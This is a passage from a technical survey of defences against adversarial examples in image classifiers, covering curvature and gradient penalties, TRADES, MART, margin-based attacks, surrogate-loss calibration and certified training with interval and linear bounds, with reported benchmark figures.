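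After twenty epochs of CURE, networks that had first been trained normally on CIFAR-10 reached accuracies of 36.3% (standard network) and 41.4% (wide network) under 20-step PGD at 8/255. The adversarially trained networks of Mądry and colleagues scored 43.7% and 45.8%. Longer attacks lowered the wide network's accuracy only to 41.1%, and a gradient-free attack left it at 44.5%, so hidden gradients do not seem to explain the result. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call CURE comparable to adversarial training, which is generous for the standard network, since it scored 7.4 points lower. The experiment is still strong evidence about the cause of robustness, because undefended networks score about zero on this test. Lower curvature alone, without any attacked images, produced most of the robustness that adversarial training provides.

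### The local linearity measure

CURE looks at a single short step. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measure the failure of linearity across the whole budget:

γ(ε, x) = the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of | L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ·∇ₓL(x) |

This is the largest gap between the loss and its linear approximation. For a loss of 50δ² and a budget of 0.3, γ is 4.5. For any allowed change, it follows that

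| L(x + δ) − L(x) | ≤ | δ·∇ₓL(x) | + γ(ε, x)

A network with a small slope and a small γ is therefore robust at x. But γ is itself a maximum over all allowed changes, and computing it is as hard as solving the original inner problem. Qin and colleagues search for it with PGD, which gives only a lower bound on γ, so the inequality can guide training but cannot certify that the network is robust.

They first used γ to study ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with different numbers of attack steps. With one or two steps, γ was around 10, and the finished networks had an accuracy of 0.0% under a strong attack. With four or more steps, γ was around 0.1. Accuracy was then 45.91% with four steps, 46.03% with eight and 46.14% with sixteen. Trained against a short search, the networks had learned a loss so jagged that the search failed, although adversarial inputs remained. (Gradient alignment,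 a later remedy for one-step training, penalises input gradients that change direction within the budget.)

Their training objective, the local linearity regulariser or LLR, adds two terms to the ordinary loss:

L(x) + λγ(ε, x) + μ| δ\*·∇ₓL(x) |

where δ\* is the change at which the search found the largest gap. The γ term does most of the work. Qin and colleagues show that for cross-entropy it also limits the slope: if a quadratic approximation holds, |δ·∇ₓL| is at most √(2γ/p), where p is the probability of the correct class. With γ = 0.1 and p = 0.9, the predicted rise in the loss cannot exceed about 0.47. Dropping the slope term lowered robust accuracy from 51.13% to 49.38% on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet it cost almost six points.

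For a fair comparison, they retrained the competing methods with the same wide network and similar training schedules. The strongest attack aimed at every wrong class in turn, with 20 random starts:

| Method, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | Clean | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| CURE | 84.31% | 45.43% |
| Adversarial training | 85.11% | 48.79% |
| TRADES | 87.40% | 49.48% |
| LLR | 86.83% | 51.13% |

With a deeper network, LLR reached 52.81%, level with the 52.58% measured for the best published TRADES network. Under a weaker attack, which does not target each wrong class in turn, adversarial training came out slightly ahead of LLR on both networks. On the shallower network, switching to the stronger attack lowered adversarial training's accuracy by 5.6 points and LLR's by only 2.2, as one would expect if the loss around LLR's images is smoother and easier to search.

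On ImageNet at 4/255, LLR achieved 72.7% clean and 47.0% robust accuracy, compared with 69.2% and 39.7% for adversarial training. The test used only 1,000 images, but the resulting sampling error of about 1.6 points on each robust figure is too small to explain a seven-point difference. At 16/255, no method exceeded 8% robust accuracy, and LLR's clean accuracy fell to 51.2%.

Training on ImageNet with LLR took 7 hours on 128 of Google's TPU chip cores, compared with 36 hours for adversarial training. Most of this fivefold saving comes from LLR using two search steps instead of the baseline's thirty. In the paper's CIFAR-10 experiments, adversarial training gained almost nothing beyond four steps, so a shorter baseline might have narrowed the gap in training time considerably. LLR's best results on CIFAR-10 needed 10 or 15 search steps, more than the seven in the recipe of Mądry and colleagues.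 Its advantage is clearest when the search has to be short, although it scored only 1.60% with one step. With two steps and no slope term, it scored 44.50% under the strongest attack, while two-step adversarial training scored zero.

In 2024, Rocamora and colleagues proposed ELLE, a penalty that avoids the search. As *SORA* (2026) describes it, ELLE picks two random points within the budget and a third on the line between them. It penalises the squared difference between the loss at the third point and the value given by linear interpolation between the losses at the other two. This takes three forward passes and no input gradients. However, random points will usually miss the worst violation of linearity, and ELLE only supplements training on attacked images.

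### Smooth activations and the return of the plain penalty

By 2019, a penalty on the gradient alone looked inferior to both adversarial training and methods that control curvature. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, went back to it and reached a different conclusion. They trained a Swin transformer, a modern image network, with cross-entropy plus the ℓ1 norm of the input gradient, using double backpropagation on unaltered images only. Relative to the loss, the penalty was 1.5 times as strong as the Taylor expansion prescribes. The results under AutoAttack on ImageNet were:

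| Training | Clean | ε = 1/255 | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% | 1.85 |
| Three-step PGD at 4/255 | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% | 2.94 |

The penalty reached 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training with 63% of the compute. Strengthening it raised robust accuracy to 52.48% but lowered clean accuracy to 76.20%. The near tie at smaller perturbation budgets somewhat overstates how well the penalty compares, because the adversarially trained network was trained for 4/255. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with a much smaller network, the penalty gave 39.60% robust accuracy, compared with 42.05% for adversarial training, and its clean accuracy was eight points higher.

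Small gradients can hide adversarial inputs, so Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues checked whether this was happening in the penalised network. Doubling the length of most of the attacks in AutoAttack changed their success rate by 0.02 percentage points. Attack images made for the adversarially trained network left the penalised network's accuracy at 63.59%, while attacks of the same kind using its own gradients reduced it to 54%. If those gradients had been misleading, the images made for the other network would probably have reduced accuracy more.

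They attribute the earlier failures to the ReLU. To test this, they took a trained ResNet-50, an older convolutional design, and made copies in which smooth functions called GELU and SiLU replaced every ReLU. Both curves resemble a ReLU with the corner rounded off. After a short period of retraining to restore accuracy, each copy went through the same 50 epochs with either the gradient penalty or three-step PGD:

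| Activation | Penalty: clean | Penalty: AutoAttack | PGD: clean | PGD: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GELU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Smooth activations add one or two points to adversarial training. They matter more for the gradient penalty, which fails without them but comes within three points of adversarial training when they are used.

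To see why, suppose a hidden unit computes ReLU(w·x + b) and passes the result on with weight v. The unit contributes v·w to the input gradient when it is active and nothing when it is inactive. Lowering b could switch the unit off and remove its contribution, but the contribution stays constant until then, so its derivative with respect to b is zero and gradient descent has no signal to lower b. With a smooth activation, the contribution fades gradually as b falls, so the derivative provides that signal. Finlay and Oberman still got useful robustness from ReLU networks, probably because a finite step measures the loss at a point where some units have switched on or off.

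This difficulty is worse for penalties on exact second derivatives, because the second derivatives of a ReLU network's class scores are zero away from the corners. *Shortcut Invariance* (2025), which penalises sensitivity to misleading features, therefore uses GELU, a smooth version of the ReLU. Qin and colleagues chose softplus, which is also smooth.

Smoothness does not fully explain the 2024 success of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, who also found that training collapsed, even in smooth networks, without an adaptive optimiser and a very low initial learning rate. A smoother activation is also not always better. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, varied how sharply the activation function bends in adversarially trained networks. Robust accuracy peaked when the largest second derivative was between 4 and 10, though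 they trained only one network at each setting. By their formulas, this value is 0.25 for standard softplus and 0.5 for SiLU, well below that range. The best range for a gradient penalty may differ, since their explanation concerns the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights, not the input.

The remaining gap of 4.5 points on ImageNet is what we would expect from the example of 50δ². The penalised and adversarially trained networks had nearly identical gradients and curvature at the images themselves, but both rose faster in the penalised network along the path from an image to its attacked version. The penalty controls the loss only at the training images, and the network is less smooth between those images and the edge of the budget.

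Another experiment suggests that robustness depends on more than the size of the gradient. Large gradient entries tend to fall on the edges of objects in the image in robust networks, and away from those edges in ordinary ones. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a network to align its gradients with image edges, with no penalty on their size. It reached 35.02% accuracy under AutoAttack.

Other recent penalties act on the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every class score with respect to every input value. *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* (2025) gives a computationally efficient way to estimate the length of the Jacobian's longest row, which limits how fast any single score can change. Penalising this length improved accuracy under FGSM and PGD on two mid-sized image collections. These gains are hard to compare with the ImageNet result because they were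 not tested with an attack as strong as AutoAttack. All of these penalties act at or near the training images, whereas Lipschitz-constrained networks limit the slope everywhere by construction.

### An exact penalty for two classes

In one setting, adversarial training is equivalent to a penalty without any approximation. Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2021), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, consider classifiers that divide the input space into a region A, labelled 1, and the rest, labelled 0. The region may have any shape, and the loss is the plain error rate. An attacker can cause an error at a point if the classifier is already wrong there, or if it is right but the boundary is less than ε away. Therefore:

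robust error = ordinary error + ε · Per(A)

where ε · Per(A) is the share of the data that the classifier gets right but that lies within ε of the boundary. If 5% of points are wrong and another 8% are right but too close, the robust error is 13%.

Per stands for perimeter. Dividing the share of data in a thin strip by the strip's width gives something like a length. As ε shrinks, this approaches the length of the boundary, with more weight where data are dense. *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning* (2022) shows that, under some conditions, adversarial training with a very small budget selects the classifier with the smallest perimeter among those tied for the lowest ordinary error. Classifiers may tie, for instance, because they differ only where there are no data.

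The identity is useful because it leads to a convex problem, in which every local minimum is global, though solving the inner problem is still necessary to find out whether a point lies within ε of the boundary. The convex problem replaces the region with a function u that takes values between 0 and 1. The perimeter becomes the adversarial total variation, which measures how far u rises above its value at each point of class 0 within the budget, and how far it falls below its value at each point of class 1, averaged over the data and divided by ε. Bungert and colleagues proved that cutting a solution u at a threshold gives an optimal region for the original problem.

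In *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation*, Bungert and Schmitt (2026) take a step towards solving this problem numerically. They replace the single worst point around each input with a probability distribution over all the points an attacker could reach, and express the total variation as a maximum over such distributions. Researchers in image processing have used a similar reformulation to derive denoising algorithms that provably converge. An obstacle remains for neural networks because the problem is convex in the function u but not in the weights of a network that computes u.

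## Changing the loss function

Cross-entropy is a good substitute for the error rate on unaltered inputs, but several researchers have argued that it is a poor one when an attacker chooses the input. They keep the worst-case objective and change the loss inside it, either when updating the weights or when generating the attack.

### Splitting the robust error

The exact penalty of Bungert and colleagues rests on splitting the robust error into outright mistakes and correct answers too close to the boundary. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, had already used this split to design a loss:

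robust error = ordinary error + boundary error

The two terms can conflict. In one example, the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates between two classes in intervals of width ε. A classifier that labels every interval correctly has an ordinary error of 0%, but its robust error is 100% because every input lies within ε of a boundary. A classifier that gives every input the same label has an ordinary error of 50%, and its robust error is also 50% because changing the input never changes its answer.

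Neither term is smooth, so Zhang and colleagues replaced both. With two classes, let f(x) be a score whose sign gives the answer, and let φ be a decreasing loss that is at least 1 when its argument is zero or negative. The boundary error is then no higher than

the average over x of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of φ( f(x)·f(x + δ)/λ ) ]

If an allowed change flips the answer, the two scores have opposite signs, so their product is negative and φ is at least 1. Dividing by λ does not change the product's sign, so the bound holds for every positive λ.

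Their method, TRADES, extends this to many classes by comparing lists of class probabilities:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ L(θ, x, y) + β · the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) ) ]

Here p(x) is the list of probabilities for x, and the weight β is 1/λ. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over classes of pₖ(x)·log( pₖ(x)/pₖ(x + δ) ), which is zero when the two lists agree. Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 on the attacked one. The clean cross-entropy is 0.11 and the divergence is 0.23. With the usual β of 6, the total is 1.46, nearly all of it due to the change in the prediction. The loss in ordinary adversarial training would be 0.51, the cross-entropy on the attacked image.

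The guarantee covers only two classes, and Zhang and colleagues call the general algorithm heuristic. Even with two classes, the bound was roughly twice the measured robust error in a test on handwritten 1s and 3s. The error was about 0.006, and the bound exceeded it by less than 0.007, a gap they describe as very small.

The inner search changes too. The attacker now looks for the change that moves the prediction furthest, whatever the label. This search can't start at the image itself, where the divergence is at its minimum of zero and has no gradient. The algorithm therefore adds faint random noise, about a quarter of an 8-bit level, before taking ten gradient steps. Because the second term does not involve the label, it also works on unlabelled images. (Adversarial logit pairing, an earlier method, also ties the clean and attacked outputs together, but its attack uses the label.)

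The weight β sets the balance between the two kinds of error. On CIFAR-10, with a mid-sized network, the results were:

| β | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Raising β from 2 to 5 increased robust accuracy by 2.4 points and reduced clean accuracy by 3.5 points. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, raising β from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy by 4.6 points and reduced clean accuracy by only 0.25 points.

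With a wide network and β = 6, TRADES scored 56.61% under 20-step PGD, compared with 47.04% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. Under AutoAttack, a stronger test, Croce and Hein measured 53.08% and 44.04%, still a nine-point lead. The lead is much smaller when both methods use the same training schedule. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020) trained a wide network with each method and found a lead of 3.7 points under PGD at each method's best epoch. Qin and colleagues found a lead of 0.7 points under a stronger attack. TRADES remains a standard baseline, and *SORA* still uses it with β = 6.

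### More weight on misclassified images

An adversarial input changes a network's answer from right to wrong, so an image that the network already misclassifies strictly has no adversarial version. Adversarial training still treats all images alike. To test whether this matters, Wang and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD. The network misclassified 13% of the training images even without an attack. They then retrained it several times, each time changing how they handled either these images or an equal number that the network had classified correctly.

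Leaving the misclassified images unperturbed sharply reduced the final robustness, while leaving the correctly classified ones unperturbed reduced it only slightly. Attacking the misclassified images with FGSM instead of PGD made almost no difference. Adding a divergence term like the one in TRADES to the loss on misclassified images improved robustness considerably, and by more than adding it to the loss on correctly classified images. The loss therefore seems to matter more than the strength of the attack for images that the network gets wrong.

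Their method, MART, builds this into the loss:

B(x + δ) + β · KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) ) · ( 1 − p_y(x) )

where p_y(x) is the probability of the correct class on the clean image. The last factor replaces a hard division into right and wrong. An image whose correct class has a probability of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.1, and one at 0.2 gets a weight of 0.8. The divergence term can be small for correctly classified images because it is nearly redundant there: if the clean answer is right, an attack changes the answer exactly when it causes an error, and the first term already penalises errors.

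That first term, B, is the cross-entropy on the attacked image plus −log(1 − q), where q is the highest probability of any wrong class. The added term widens the gap between the correct class and the most probable wrong class. The attack maximises ordinary cross-entropy, as in the method of Mądry and colleagues.

On the wide network, again at each method's best epoch, MART came out ahead under both PGD and CW, an attack that maximises a difference between class scores:

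| Training | 20-step PGD | CW |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 52.68% | 50.73% |
| TRADES | 56.40% | 51.98% |
| MART | 58.56% | 54.58% |

MART's lead over plain PGD training falls from 5.9 points to 3.9 when the attack stops using cross-entropy.

*Robust shortcut and disordered robustness* (Li and Spratling, 2025) bases the weights on vulnerability, the amount by which an attack raises the loss, instead of confidence on the clean image. The two measures can rank images in opposite orders. If an attack lowers the probability of the correct class from 0.9 to 0.1, the loss rises by 2.20, but the weight in MART is 0.1. If the probability falls from 0.2 to 0.15, the loss rises by 0.29 and the weight is 0.8.

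They chose this measure because adversarial training protects images very unevenly. In an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, about 20% of the training images could still be attacked successfully within the budget, and about 5% within a third of it. Yet roughly half withstood twice the budget along the direction of attack. Training can lower the average loss by leaving some images vulnerable while making others far more robust than necessary. When Li and Spratling penalised changes in the class scores of the most vulnerable tenth of images, robustness on test images rose, although clean accuracy fell. This counts against the popular strategy of using larger perturbations on the images that are hardest to attack, since those are already more robust than they need to be.

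### Separate objectives for attacker and defender

TRADES and MART mainly change the loss that the weight update minimises. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, object to the loss that the attack maximises. Up to a constant factor, cross-entropy is an upper bound on the classification error. Minimising this bound in training therefore limits the error, but an attack that maximises it may not cause a misclassification, because the bound can be high even when the answer is correct.

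Their example has two points that an attacker might reach, with ten classes:

| Point | True class | Highest wrong class | Answer | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.11 | 0.10 | Correct | 2.21 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.51 | Wrong | 0.71 |

At A, the network gives every class a low probability, but the correct class still narrowly ranks first. Cross-entropy is higher at A than at B, so an attacker who maximises it chooses A and misses the adversarial input at B.

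This problem gets worse as the number of classes grows. The loss on a wrong answer is at least log 2, or 0.69, while with K classes the loss on a right answer can be almost log K. A loss between these values can therefore come from either a right or a wrong answer. With two classes the range is empty, with ten it runs from 0.69 to 2.30, and with a thousand it extends to 6.91. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026), whose training objective is the probability that a perturbation is harmless, has the same problem. It finds no tractable formula connecting margins with cross-entropy, so it bases its bound on the lowest loss that a successful attack can have.

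Even a perfect search for the input change that maximises cross-entropy can miss one that causes a misclassification. Robey and colleagues describe a three-class linear classifier for which the maximum cross-entropy is 0.97. The change that produces this maximum lowers the correct class's score to 0.2, but the input is still classified correctly because the two wrong classes score 0. Another change of the same length gives the correct class a score of 0.43 and one of the wrong classes 0.57. The input is then misclassified, although the cross-entropy is only 0.92.

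Their conclusion that using a surrogate in this way "voids all guarantees" of robustness goes too far, because a true maximum below log 2 still rules out every error. Their examples show only that a high maximum does not imply that the network is vulnerable, and that training may concentrate on harmless inputs while harmful ones lie nearby.

Their remedy is to have the attacker maximise the margin, meaning the score of a wrong class minus the score of the correct one. The attack, called BETA, works as follows:

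1. Start a separate perturbation for each wrong class.
2. Move each one by projected gradient steps that raise the margin of its own class.
3. Keep the perturbation with the highest margin.

If the highest achievable margin is positive, the input that achieves it is adversarial. Otherwise, no adversarial input exists within the budget. Maximising the margin therefore also maximises the error, without a surrogate loss. This holds only for the true maximum, however, and a gradient search on margins can stall just as one on cross-entropy can. With ten classes, BETA also needs nine searches instead of one.

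To train a network, Robey and colleagues run BETA on each image and then update the weights to lower the cross-entropy on the resulting image. The attacker and the defender now have different objectives, so the game is no longer zero-sum.

There is good evidence that margin losses make attacks stronger. Croce and Hein ran PGD on 43 defended networks with several losses. The most successful version of PGD left an average accuracy of 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.42% with a loss based on the difference between scores. Their improved search lowered these figures to 54.00% and 49.46%, so changing the loss reduced accuracy more than four times as much as improving the search. Several of the 43 defences were weak but had looked stronger under cross-entropy attacks. For the network of Mądry and colleagues, cross-entropy was only 0.5 points less effective than a margin-type loss, and for TRADES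 it was 2.2 points less effective.

BETA is almost as strong an attack as AutoAttack. On nine leading networks from RobustBench, 30 steps of BETA gave robust accuracies only 0.03 to 0.17 points higher than AutoAttack did, in about a fifth of the time. But one of AutoAttack's components, a targeted attack with a margin-type loss, did at least as well as BETA on all nine networks when it also ran for 30 steps, so the results support margin losses in general more than BETA in particular.

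The case for changing the training attack is weaker. Robey and colleagues trained a mid-sized network on CIFAR-10 in four ways, with ten attack steps each, and tested it with PGD and with the adaptive version of PGD from AutoAttack:

| Training | Clean, best epoch | 10-step PGD, best epoch | Adaptive PGD, best epoch | Adaptive PGD, last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 83.71% | 46.74% | 44.36% | 42.62% |
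| TRADES | 81.64% | 47.85% | 43.34% | 41.33% |
| MART | 78.80% | 49.08% | 45.00% | 42.90% |
| BETA | 85.37% | 45.67% | 44.32% | 44.12% |

At the best epoch, BETA training produces models that are no more robust than those from PGD training, although their clean accuracy is 1.7 points higher. With twenty attack steps, BETA's robust accuracy rises to 45.27%, but its clean accuracy falls by three points and the attack takes twice as much computation. BETA's clearest advantage is at the last epoch, because it largely avoids robust overfitting, the decline in test robustness late in training. If the attacker's use of cross-entropy were the main obstacle to robustness, correcting it should also have raised robust accuracy at the best epoch.

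The table also shows that, under the stronger attack, MART's lead over PGD training shrinks from 2.3 points to 0.6 and TRADES falls behind.

### When minimising a surrogate minimises robust error

Theorists study more generally which surrogate losses are calibrated, that is, for which losses minimising the surrogate at each input also minimises the error there. Without an attacker, several common losses are calibrated, including the logistic and hinge losses. Both are convex, meaning that the curve between any two of its points never rises above the straight line joining them.

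Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020), in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, proved that no convex loss on the margin is calibrated for the robust error of linear classifiers. If an attacker can shift the score by 1, any score between −1 and 1 counts as an error, whichever label is correct. For an input that is equally likely to have either label, a score of 2 is right half the time even under attack, while a score of 0 is always wrong. But the average logistic loss is 1.13 at a score of 2 and 0.69 at a score of 0, so minimising it gives a score of 0. The same happens with every convex loss φ, because φ(α) + φ(−α) is convex and symmetric in the score α, so it is minimised at α = 0.

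Adversarial training does not use the plain loss, but first maximises it over the budget. Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021) proved in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* that these maximised convex losses are also not calibrated for a broad range of models, including neural networks. *A Finer Calibration Analysis for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) extended the result for plain convex losses to neural networks and to the class of all functions.

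Giving up convexity isn't enough by itself. *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2022) rules out the sigmoid and ramp losses, two well-known non-convex choices. The sigmoid loss 1 − tanh(α) fails because its values at α and −α always add up to 2, so on an ambiguous input a score of zero is as good as one safely away from zero. Shifting the curve sideways to 1 − tanh(α − 1) breaks the tie. The sum is then 3.52 at zero and 2.04 at a score of 3, so minimising the loss moves the score away from zero.

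Robey and colleagues present the 2021 work of Awasthi and colleagues as a challenge to the 2020 result, but the two papers agree that convex losses fail. The theory shows that cross-entropy can fail, but it does not establish that this failure limits the networks people train. Awasthi and colleagues suggest that the lack of a principled surrogate may explain why robust accuracy is so far below clean accuracy. However, the counterexample depends on an input that is equally likely to belong to either class. Bao and colleagues note that a convex loss can be calibrated if labels are never that uncertain, and most photographs in CIFAR-10 have a clear label.

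Calibration at every input may also fail to guarantee consistency, the corresponding property for the average over all the data. The two are equivalent without an attacker. Under attack, however, the loss at one input depends on the scores at its neighbours, so a single function may not achieve the best scores chosen for each input separately.

TRADES has these problems too. It minimises an upper bound on the robust error, but the weights that minimise the bound do not necessarily minimise the error itself. Robey and colleagues also regard its objective as uncalibrated.

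### Recent losses under AutoAttack

Work on calibration has produced new losses as well as negative results. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) tests an adversarial version of the comp-sum losses, a family that includes cross-entropy. Averaged over three runs, networks trained with this loss were more accurate under AutoAttack than those trained with TRADES, by at least 0.6 points in the main comparison but only 0.29 points on a dataset of house numbers. On CIFAR-100, the largest network gained 1.12 points of robust accuracy and 2.54 of clean accuracy. These gains are modest, but robust and clean accuracy do not usually rise together.

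You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, leave the attack alone and change only the weight update. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the class scores, and its curvature never exceeds ½. If the attack changes the list of scores by Δ, it follows that

L(x + δ) ≤ L(x) + Δ·( p(x) − y ) + ¼‖Δ‖²

Here y is a list with a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and ‖Δ‖ is the Euclidean length of Δ. Training minimises the right-hand side. The difference p(x) − y is the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores, so computing the second term needs no extra backward pass.

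Suppose a two-class network gives scores of 2 and 0 on a clean image, where the first class is correct, and an attack changes both scores to 1. The three terms are then 0.13, 0.24 and 0.50. Their sum is 0.87, which is above the actual loss of 0.69 on the attacked image. The last term penalises any movement of the scores, much as the divergence in TRADES penalises any movement of the probabilities. The bound does not certify robustness, because it limits the loss only for the change that the attack found.

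You and Lee combined the bound with nine existing methods on CIFAR-10. The robust accuracies under AutoAttack include the following, where every attack except PGD takes a single step:

| Attack used in training | Cross-entropy | Quadratic bound | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ten steps | 48.33% | 49.91% | +1.58 |
| N-FGSM | 45.17% | 47.00% | +1.83 |
| FGSM-CKPT | 37.22% | 41.53% | +4.31 |
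| FGSM-UAP | 47.75% | 47.76% | +0.01 |
| FGSM-RS | 43.34% | 38.48% | −4.86 |

The method with the lowest starting point gained the most. You and Lee attribute the drop with FGSM-RS to misleading attack images, which make the bound smooth the network in the wrong places. They also tried shifting gradually from the bound back to cross-entropy during training. With PGD, this gave a smaller gain in robust accuracy, 0.69 points, but raised clean accuracy from 81.53% to 82.78%, whereas using the bound throughout lowered it to 80.24%.

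Training the same network with TRADES took 3.50 hours and gave 50.16% accuracy under AutoAttack. PGD training with the quadratic bound took 2.64 hours and came within 0.25 points of that accuracy.

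## Minimising a provable upper bound

Any of the defences so far might still fail against a better attack. Defences had often failed this way, including defensive distillation, so Wong and Kolter (2017) looked for guarantees. In *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope*, they argued that hardening a classifier means guaranteeing its answers even against an attacker who knows every weight. Training should then minimise an upper bound on the true worst-case loss.

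Current verifiers can rarely prove that adversarially trained networks are robust. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) trained a CIFAR-10 network against PGD at 2/255, and it kept 72.41% accuracy under AutoAttack. With 1,000 seconds per image, their verifier could not prove robustness for any of the first ten images. The network may still be robust on most of them, since exact verification is hard in general. Certified training includes a provable bound in the loss, so it favours networks whose robustness is easy to prove.

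### Intervals, layer by layer

The cheapest bound comes from interval bound propagation (IBP), which tracks the lowest and highest value that each unit could take:

1. Give every input value the interval from x − ε to x + ε.
2. At a linear layer with weights W and constants b, describe the incoming intervals by their centres μ and radii r. The new centres are Wμ + b and the new radii are |W|r, where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights.
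3. At a ReLU, apply the function to both ends of the interval.
4. Continue to the class scores. Take the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest possible score for every other class, and compute the cross-entropy of this list.

The loss from this list is at least as high as the loss from any allowed change to the image. If it is below log 2, the image is certified. Finding the bounds takes about as much computation as two forward passes, much less than a seven-step attack.

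The drawback is that the bounds can be loose, as in the earlier example with two identical units. Suppose a network computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) for x in [−1, 1]. This is the absolute value of x, so it lies in [0, 1]. The two units receive x and −x, each with the interval [−1, 1], and after the ReLU each has the interval [0, 1]. Adding these intervals gives [0, 2], even though an output of 2 would require x to be both 1 and −1.

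Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, removed one source of looseness in the bound at the last layer. Suppose a hidden unit h lies in [0, 1], the correct class scores h + 0.5 and a wrong class scores h. Bounding the scores separately allows the wrong class to score 1 while the correct class scores 0.5, so the bounds don't prove that the correct class wins. Subtracting the two formulas before computing the bound cancels h and shows that the correct class always leads by 0.5.

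Their training loss is

κ · L(clean scores) + (1 − κ) · L(worst-case scores)

where κ falls from 1 to about ½ during training. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this raised the best certified accuracy for a single network from 21.78% to 32.04%. On ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, it certified 6.13% at 1/255, where guessing among the thousand classes would give 0.1%.

Such a loose bound can work because the weights adapt to it during training. If the network above computed ReLU(x) + ReLU(x), the intervals would again give [0, 2], but that range would now be exact. Interval bounds are exact when all the paths from an input to a score change the score in the same direction, and training can move the weights towards this condition. In the CTBENCH experiments, an IBP-trained network at 2/255 had a certified accuracy of 55.99% and an accuracy under attack of 56.10%, so almost every image that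 withstood the attack was also certified.

The adaptation is specific to intervals. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reports results for an IBP-trained network for handwritten digits at ε = 0.3. Intervals certified 89.32% of the images, but CROWN, which normally gives much tighter bounds, certified only 34.74%.

### Linear relaxations

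Wong and Kolter enclosed all the scores that an attacker could produce in a convex set, using straight lines in place of each ReLU. Suppose a unit's input v lies between l and u. If l and u have the same sign, the ReLU is linear over the whole range and needs no approximation. If l is negative and u is positive, the output satisfies

λv ≤ ReLU(v) ≤ u(v − l)/(u − l)

for any slope λ between 0 and 1. Wong and Kolter's relaxation sets λ = u/(u − l), which makes the two lines parallel. CROWN sets λ to 0 if −l is at least as large as u, and to 1 otherwise, because this leaves the smaller area between the lines.

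Each bound remains a formula in the original input, so terms in that input can cancel when bounds are added. In the example, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. The x terms cancel, so the sum is at most 1. The lower bounds, x/2 and −x/2, add up to 0. The relaxation therefore gives [0, 1], which is the exact range.

Following these formulas back through every layer can make training up to hundreds of times slower, according to Zhang and colleagues. Their method, CROWN-IBP, uses intervals to find l and u for the hidden units and linear bounds only for the final scores. During training it shifts gradually from this mixed bound to plain intervals. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, it raised certified accuracy from 44.12% with IBP to 53.97%.

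Bounds of this kind also work outside image classification. In *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wendl, Koller and colleagues passed whole sets of disturbed inputs through networks that control machines and penalised the size of the resulting output sets. They could verify these controllers for input disturbances up to nine times as large as for controllers trained in the standard way.

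### Networks with a limited slope

Another way to get a guarantee is to build a network whose class scores cannot change quickly as the input changes. A function is 1-Lipschitz under the ℓ∞ norm if a change of size ε in the input moves its output by at most ε. If every class score has this property, an attacker can lower the correct score by at most ε and raise a wrong one by at most ε. The prediction is therefore guaranteed to hold if the correct score leads every other score by more than 2ε, or 0.063 for a budget of 8/255. Checking this takes a single forward pass.

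An ordinary linear layer is 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm only if the absolute weights into each unit sum to at most 1. With 3,072 inputs, the average absolute weight could not exceed about 0.0003, which severely restricts what a ReLU network can compute. An ℓ∞-distance network therefore uses units that output the largest absolute difference between an input and its corresponding weight. This output can never change by more than the largest change in any input. But only one input determines the output at a time, so the gradient is zero for all the other weights, which makes training difficult.

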